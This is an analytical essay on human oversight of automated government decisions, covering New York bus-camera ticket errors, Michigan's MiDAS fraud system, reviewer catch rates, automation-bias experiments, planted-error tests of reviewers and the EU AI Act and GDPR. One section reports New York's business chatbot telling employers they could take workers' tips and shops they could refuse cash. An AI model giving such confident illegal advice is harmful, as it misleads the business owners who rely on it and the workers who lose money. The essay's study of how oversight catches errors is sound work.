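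The city's transportation department says that a person reviews every ticket. It would not say how many people do this, or why they missed so many errors. Workload may be one reason for the missed errors. The city's automated cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, record more than 40,000 violations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 48 people. If there were 16 reviewers, they would have ten seconds per case.

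Reviewers with more time could have caught only some of the errors. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane, which an attentive reviewer could have noticed. But a photograph doesn't show whether a route is still in its warning period, so the reviewer also needs to know the date on which fines begin. Checking that date and the parking map before the route went live would have prevented almost all 3,800 errors. The camera company, Hayden AI, told The Public's Radio for *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that this was a configuration problem and had nothing to do with the AI. That distinction made no difference to the drivers, and if it is correct, testing the image recognition alone would not have been enough.

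The MTA cancelled all the mistaken tickets and promised refunds, even to drivers who had not complained, which is how later review should work. But a repeated error can become expensive before anyone corrects it. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists fines that rise from $50 for a first offence to $250 from the fifth onwards. George Han, who had parked legally, received about ten tickets, and at those rates ten offences within a year cost $2,000. The system could at least hold back further fines for a place where a driver is already disputing one.

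### A chatbot that gave illegal advice

In October 2023 New York launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Wilkins recounts in *Fight City Hall* that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shopkeepers they could refuse cash. Both practices are illegal. After journalists published such answers in March 2024, Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some were wrong but left the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that readers who tried the chatbot themselves kept getting illegal advice.

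The city improved some answers, limited what users could ask and told them not to treat the responses as legal advice. That warning left users to check the answers themselves. A shopkeeper who asks whether a shop may refuse cash does not know the answer, so is poorly placed to spot a wrong one. An official who reads a proposed decision has at least a chance of recognising a mistake.

A chatbot's errors are also harder to correct than a wrongful fine. The city knows who received a ticket, but it may not know which employer kept tips on the chatbot's advice, and the workers who lost the money never used the chatbot. The city could have recorded questions and answers, asked users for permission to contact them, and sent corrections. It could also have had lawyers write answers to common legal questions for the software to choose from, and had staff answer the rest.

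A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot, partly to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. This was 22 months after the first reports that it gave illegal advice. Building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, according to StateScoop. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a much larger digital project on which the city had spent $100 million. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that MyCity's contracts and projects were poorly managed.

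### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

The state of Michigan has published error rates for the same kind of decision with and without human involvement, which none of these cities has done. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed all the fraud penalties that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

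| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The first figure is a little lower than the 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which came from an early batch of cases. In most reversals, the agency still thought that people had been overpaid but found that they had not intended to commit fraud.

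The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but the table cannot show how much of the difference investigators caused. The computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. The review also left out everyone investigators had cleared, so the 44% error rate is weak evidence of what share of the computer's errors they caught. Suppose the computer was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it referred, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, investigators must have caught about 73 of the 85 errors, or 86%. If the computer sent them much stronger cases, they may have caught very few.

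Either way, 44% is a terrible result for a process that includes a trained person. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 of these reversals. In 72%, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have hidden a job. Investigators who accepted this method repeated the computer's error. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after contacting the claimant and learning something that a phone call before the penalty could have revealed.

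Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who was paid every two weeks and reported half of her pay for each week. Her employer reported the actual amount for each week, and the computer classified the mismatch as fraud. Clearing her name took a year and a half, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the very end. Anyone who added up the two sets of figures could have seen the likely explanation in minutes.

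The computer sometimes lacked information too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a serious fault in importing data. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone, and it later agreed to refund more than $20.8 million.

### A safer arrangement

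These cases support requiring a person's approval before a city refuses or suspends a benefit, or accuses someone of fraud. That person needs the authority to change the result and information that the software has not used, which will often come from the applicant. Somebody also has to approve the software's rule and the data behind it, because reviewers in Michigan and New York missed errors that affected thousands of cases in the same way. Small deductions like those in The Hague can go ahead without approval if an employee can quickly restore the money, though data protection law may require more.

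Notice has to reach the person before the decision takes effect. In Michigan, only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, went through the appeals process. The agency eventually reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed. An office that treats the lack of an appeal as agreement can therefore be wrong most of the time. The notices may be part of the reason. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found them inadequate, so people could not appeal in time.

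The notice should give reasons that the person can check. Listing the two income figures for each week, and the source of each, would have helped Martin more than "Your reported income does not match our records." *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation on Rotterdam, describes benefit recipients who often do not know that the city is using their data and lack the means to challenge the result. At a council committee meeting in 2021, one of them, Mrs Ceylan, asked to see everything in her file, including officials' notes. Smart Check's explainable model could have supplied part of this information if Amsterdam had shown applicants, as well as investigators, which features raised their scores.

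Benefit payments should continue during an appeal. Suppose 100 people appeal, each appeal takes two months, and the benefit is €1,000 a month. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in one year. If 41 of the 100 appeals succeed, stopping payment withholds €82,000 from people who were entitled to it, while continuing pays €118,000 to people who were not. Continuing is better if a euro wrongly withheld does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a euro wrongly paid, which is almost certainly true for someone with no other income. The city can also recover some of the €118,000, and faster hearings reduce both sums. A city can apply the same principle to fines by not collecting them while they are disputed.

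Random checks of unflagged cases show what the software misses. If a city checks 300 unflagged applications and finds nine with serious errors, about 3% of all unflagged applications probably have them. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The checks should be light and use documents the city already has, since people nobody suspects should not have to put up with a home visit. If these files are mixed with flagged ones and reviewers aren't told which are which, it is also harder for them to treat every file as suspicious. The city can later use the results as training data, so that the data do not come only from people somebody already suspected.

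A named official must be able to switch the system off and should decide beforehand what would justify doing so, such as a set share of appeals succeeding or a gap between groups that lasts several months. New York's chatbot stayed online until a new mayor took office. The city also needs enough trained staff to take over the work, and their decisions need the same tests as the software's. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers whose biases it had measured. It promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

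## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Amsterdam measured the errors made by its caseworkers as well as those made by its software. Any organisation that relies on human review should do the same, because reviewers can add more errors than they remove.

Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catching 40% of the errors but wrongly overriding 3% of the correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 80 errors and misses 120, but also introduces errors into 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs. The total number of errors rises from 200 to 414.

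This reviewer leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, so they are not especially careless. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly overriding even 3% of them creates many new errors. Only 80 of the reviewer's 374 overrides, about one in five, are justified. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Errors without review | Errors with review |
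|---|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 414 |
| The reviewer catches every error | 200 | 294 |
| The reviewer wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs instead of 3% | 200 | 169 |
| The software is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2% | 1,000 | 870 |
| The reviewer sees only the 1,000 riskiest outputs, which contain 100 of the errors | 200 | 187 |

With a catch rate of 40%, review here reduces the number of errors only if the wrongful override rate is below about 0.8%. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore make the results worse, even if they catch more errors.

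These totals give all errors equal weight. Under the approval rule, this reviewer could still reduce total harm if a wrong output did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a wrongful override, not counting delay and staff time.

### People and software together

Many experiments compare people alone, software alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

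People who used AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as a human in the loop does.

The average combines very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

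One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own score. In classifying birds, people's accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI.

Out of 1,000 bird images, errors fell from the AI's 270 to 100. People must therefore have corrected at least 170 of the 270, a catch rate of at least 63%. Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, errors rose from 270 to 310, but the catch rate can't be calculated from these totals. People may have corrected 50 errors and added 90, or corrected 150 and added 190. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy can't tell these cases apart, although they need different remedies.

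This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations often automate a decision when they believe the software is better at it. But the people in the hotel experiment saw only the text of the review, whereas a caseworker can phone the applicant.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

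The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI explained its output, and results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These comparisons can't establish cause, because the experiments differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

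### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias could explain why reviewers miss errors. Laboratory studies in aviation and healthcare have found it repeatedly. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether it also affects decisions in the public sector.

Participants in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had.

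In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. A second experiment, with 904 people, also found no significant difference. About four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is borderline (one-sided p = 0.04, two-sided p = 0.08), and the effect was no stronger when the score came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants.

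The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than a Dutch teacher with the same score. They were also less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. The survey took place in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to select families for scrutiny. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but the experiment did not measure how long any such effect lasted.

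The study also gave participants an easier task than many reviewers have, because the evaluation that contradicted the score was in the same table. Michigan's investigators could have found the contrary evidence only by contacting the claimant or questioning how the agency had averaged wages.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment on hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The researchers had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then made 12 choices between pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they picked performed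 well.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect the applicants. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

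Yet even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants often overrode the AI, but their choices still reflected its discrimination, so a high override rate does not show that reviewers catch the right errors.

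The experiment left out some of what real reviewers can do, such as interviewing an applicant. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override it and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who is good at the task today may get worse after months of relying on software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with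 those done without AI in the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The doctors may not have lost any skill, because the later patients were slightly younger and more often male than the earlier ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could also explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

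A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than adenoma detection, which requires laboratory confirmation.

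| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate was still higher after the researchers removed the AI, but this improvement disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Three of the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only a few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' detection rate changed little throughout.

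The trial does not rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because its 95% interval includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

Other studies of trainees are more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with AI improved later performance, but they studied only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". The evidence is too mixed for a hospital to assume that its doctors are losing or keeping their skill, but the hospital can find out by regularly measuring their performance with the software switched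 off.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers catch few errors, a rule that requires them may be worse than useless. That is Green's criticism of the oversight of government algorithms. The policies he discusses restrict fully automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. From the summary by Chiodo and colleagues, his argument can be set out in five steps:

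1. Governments allow controversial algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. This oversight generally fails to correct the algorithms' basic flaws.
3. It nevertheless makes the algorithms look legitimate.
4. It also shields the vendors and agencies from accountability.
5. An oversight rule can therefore keep a flawed algorithm in use, when the agency would otherwise have had to defend the algorithm itself.

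Oversight may fail because of poor working conditions, in which case reviewers with enough time, independent information and the authority to disagree might do much better. Chiodo and colleagues cite a proposal by Salloch and Eriksen (2024) that doctors and patients decide together whether and how to use an AI's advice. A doctor who has to justify the advice to a patient has a reason to examine it first. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

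The first premise describes many policies accurately, including Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-impact cases. The second is too broad. It fits the European hiring experiment and the Michigan case, where investigators repeated the computer's method of averaging wages, but people corrected most of the AI's errors in the bird experiment. The evidence for the second premise is strongest when the flaw affects many cases in the same way, the reviewer sees one case at a time, and nothing in the file reveals the problem.

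The third premise has less evidence behind it. Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova (2024) suggesting that people use AI more when a human is in the loop, even though accuracy may fall. That is consistent with Green's claim, but being willing to use a tool is different from the public being willing to accept a government programme. Amsterdam is a counterexample, since its tests of Smart Check gave the city reasons to stop. The fourth premise depends mostly on how the law assigns responsibility, which experiments on reviewers cannot settle.

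Green's conclusion is therefore convincing for rules that require a reviewer but don't require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. The reply about better conditions needs the same evidence. An agency that says its reviewers have enough time and information should be able to publish the share of errors they catch.

### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers wrong outputs that the organisation already knows are wrong. For a benefits office, the test could work like this:

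1. **Collect the errors.** Staff take old decisions that the office reversed on appeal, remove the personal details, and restore the software's original wrong output. They include several types of error, such as a misread payslip, a faulty rule, and a mistake that only a call to the employer would reveal.
2. **Settle the right answers.** Two experienced officials decide each test case independently, and the office drops those on which they disagree.
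3. **Hide the test files.** The office adds them to the ordinary queue, with the usual layout and plausible dates. Reviewers know that such tests take place but not which files belong to them.
4. **Protect real people.** A separate check stops test decisions from triggering payments, letters or investigations. If a test file needs a phone call, a colleague plays the employer or claimant.
5. **Record the result.** For each planted error, the office records whether the reviewer noticed it, whether the correction was right, and how long the review took.
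6. **Check the ordinary files.** Officials who know neither the software's output nor the reviewer's decision decide a sample of ordinary cases again, including every override. This gives the wrongful override rate.
7. **Repeat the test under real workload.** The office runs it again during the busiest weeks, late in the day, and when staff are absent.

Planting too many errors would make reviewers unusually watchful and inflate the catch rate. If the office adds one file with a planted error to every 100 ordinary files, and 2% of the ordinary files are already wrong, the share of files with errors rises to about 3%. At that rate, testing reviewers on 100 planted errors takes 10,000 ordinary files, or 20 weeks for an office that handles 500 a week.

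The office can measure automation bias by giving the same test cases to a second group of reviewers who do not see the software's output. If this group gets 60% right, while reviewers who see the wrong output get only 40% right, the output is probably misleading people who could have found the right answer. If both groups get 40% right, the reviewers lack skill, time or information, and a warning about automation bias will not help. The office should assign reviewers to the groups at random, since the better ones might otherwise end up in the same group.

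A similar comparison can test for selective adherence. The office prepares two versions of a file that differ only in the claimant's name and gives them to different reviewers. It would need about 1,070 files of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Dutch experiment (8.6% against 12.3%). A small city could pool its results with those of other cities.

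Some tests should never take place in live operation. A hospital can plant errors in a surgical simulator and measure how quickly surgeons take over from the robot. A warning centre needs a separate training system that cannot send alerts to the public's phones, because Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill.

### How much a test result proves

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 50%. More planted errors narrow it:

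| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |

Whether 100 errors are enough depends on the decision. In the earlier example of suspended benefits, review was worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than about 36% of the errors. Catching 40 out of 100 isn't enough to show that reviewers exceed that rate, but catching 400 out of 1,000 just about is.

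The wrongful override rate must be measured even more precisely because it applies to so many correct outputs. Suppose reviewers wrongly override 30 of 1,000 correct outputs. The 95% interval is about 2.1% to 4.3%, which would mean about 210 to 420 new errors among the 9,800 correct outputs in the opening example.

These intervals assume that the results are independent. If ten reviewers check ten errors each, and two of them approve everything, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. An office should also avoid ranking its staff on such small numbers, because a reviewer who catches four of ten errors may be better than a colleague who catches six.

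An overall catch rate can also hide poor performance on one type of error. If reviewers catch 36 of 50 misread payslips but only 4 of 50 errors caused by a faulty rule, their overall catch rate is 40%. More training on payslips would raise that rate, but reviewers would still miss most of the errors caused by the rule. The office should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error separately.

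### Keeping reviewers able to disagree

Bainbridge recommended regular practice without the machine. The Polish study suggests that this may not be enough. After the centres introduced AI, they switched it on or off according to the date, and doctors still performed almost half of the examinations in the study without it. If AI reduced their skill, that much practice did not prevent the loss. Doctors may also need to learn what they missed, for example by reviewing recordings with a colleague.

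Feedback is useful in offices too. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the European hiring experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Planted errors make this easy, since the office can show reviewers the right answer soon after the test. The office should not punish reviewers for each miss, because those who fear punishment may override anything that looks unusual, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct outputs.

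Asking officials for their own judgement before showing them the software's output preserves an independent opinion. The official reads the file and records a decision with a short reason, then sees what the software proposes. If the two differ, the official has to explain the final choice. Budzyń and colleagues mention such methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, as something to study, not as a proven remedy. These methods take time, so an office could limit them to one file in ten and all decisions that would stop someone's income. They do not suit a colonoscopy in which the software marks growths as the camera moves.

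The office should use the test results to set caseload limits. Suppose a reviewer who checks 30 files a day catches 40% of the errors, but one who checks 60 catches only 20%. If 2% of files are wrong, both catch 24 errors in 100 working days. But if each wrongly overrides 3% of the correct files, the faster reviewer adds about 176 errors and the slower one about 88. In this example, doubling the caseload doubles the wrongful overrides without catching any more errors. If the office cannot hire more reviewers, it should send them fewer and riskier files.

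Drills prepare people for events too rare to practise in ordinary work. A benefits office could switch the software off for a day to find out whether staff can still process urgent claims by hand. A warning centre could simulate a gauge showing a low river level while residents phone to say their street is flooding. If the software is wrong in every drill, people learn to distrust it, so in some drills its output should look strange but be correct.

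Between tests, the override rate can give an early warning. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they override, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 0.1% of all outputs, they catch at most 5% of the errors. An override rate near zero therefore means either that the software has become almost perfect or that people have stopped checking. The office can find out which by having someone else redo the decisions in a random sample of the approved files.

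Other signs that reviews are getting worse are shorter review times when the cases are no simpler, equal time spent on easy and difficult files, and reasons copied from one override to the next. The office should also look into any sudden rise in overrides, because the software may have changed or reviewers may have lost confidence in it. It should decide in advance what to do if the catch rate falls below the break-even point. It could reduce the caseload and test again within a month, then stop using the software for serious decisions if the second result is no better.

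## Who must oversee, and who answers for a mistake

A low catch rate can also become a legal problem, because the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively". The Act divides this work between the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, which is the hospital, warning centre or city that uses it.

### What the AI Act requires

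The provider's duties are in Article 14. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
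- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not require approval before every action, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A stop button that made a surgical robot's forceps let go of a bleeding vessel would probably not meet the "safe state" requirement.

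According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents immediately. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. People have a right to know when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

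Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard in any case, since a warning about discrimination in the European hiring experiment did not change how professionals used the AI. A regulator could check the results of a test with planted errors much more easily than an official's state of mind.

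### Which systems count as high-risk

A surgical robot's software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products, must assess the device. Guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, includes every device in the middle and upper risk classes. A commentator in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* gives AI that controls a surgical robot as an example of a safety component. But the guidance leaves out devices that a hospital makes for its own use. The high-risk rules might therefore not apply to a university hospital that built its own version of SRT-H, although its patients would face the same danger.

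Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses relevant to cities. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples, including software that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits. Software that flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, even if a case handler then investigates, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Amsterdam's Smart Check would fit this description. Software that only determines which office handles a file is not on the list. Smart Check did send files to different departments, but it did this by judging whether each file deserved investigation, so the city could hardly have relied on this exception.

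The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that adding a reviewer does not change the classification. But review does matter for some narrow or preparatory tasks. For example, the European Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision only if the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves.

The Act is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover The Hague's program for deducting income, even though such a program can repeat an error thousands of times.

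Public hazard warnings also seem to fall outside this part of the list. Annex III, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches emergency services. In the Commission's examples, a wildfire system that sends out fire crews is high-risk, while a system that forecasts disasters from weather or seismic data is not. The examples do not mention alerts to the public. An earthquake warning system might count as high-risk under another heading, such as critical infrastructure, if it also shut off a city's gas supply.

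As a result, software that ranks emergency calls may be subject to stricter oversight rules than software that alerts a million phones. Requiring a person to approve each earthquake alert would be a mistake, but warning centres would benefit from voluntarily following the Act's rules on logs and incident reports. The classification may also change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* are not final and do not bind courts.

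### New dates and the place of medical devices

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules for Annex III systems, such as benefits software, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

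Systems already in use get more time. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling the model under the old rules until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. A city that introduced a fraud model in November 2027 might therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. For surgical robots, the extra time will depend largely on which software updates regulators consider significant.

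The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most requirements apply only through the law for that sector. It did not move medical devices, so the Act still applies to them directly, as Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, emphasised. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the question of whether to move them as settled. However, the Commission can still limit individual requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and a separate revision of device law could reopen the question.

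The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires competent overseers.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already restricts automated decisions by cities. It has applied since 2018 and also covers software that follows fixed rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

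Organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused her credit after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the refusal, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

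If a city official confirms 998 of 1,000 proposed refusals, spending ten seconds on each and seeing only the software's score, the city would struggle to show that the official decided anything. The SCHUFA ruling concerned two separate companies, so courts have yet to settle how far it applies within a single authority. But European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token check does not count.

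A high rate of agreement does not prove that a review is a formality, so the city needs other evidence, such as which documents the official read, what reasons were recorded and what share of errors was caught. In Amsterdam, three employees handled a file after the system flagged it, and a refusal depended on what the investigation found, so the score itself was probably not the benefit decision. It is less clear whether being selected for an investigation is itself a "similarly significant" effect.

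People also have a right to know how an automated decision was made. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the same court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used her data. The court held that a complex formula was not enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result could help. An applicant flagged by a model like Smart Check might learn, for example, that one registered address instead of three would have put the score below the threshold. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

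These rights help people one at a time, but a court can also stop a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, explain that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it had too little transparency and too few safeguards. The Dutch government then proposed a law that the three researchers consider arguably more invasive.

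### Britain and South Korea

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with rules that generally permit automated decisions but keep stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

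For many decisions, this allows an organisation to put human review after the decision instead of before it. That can work for parking fines but is riskier for benefits, because later review depends on people complaining, and few did in Michigan.

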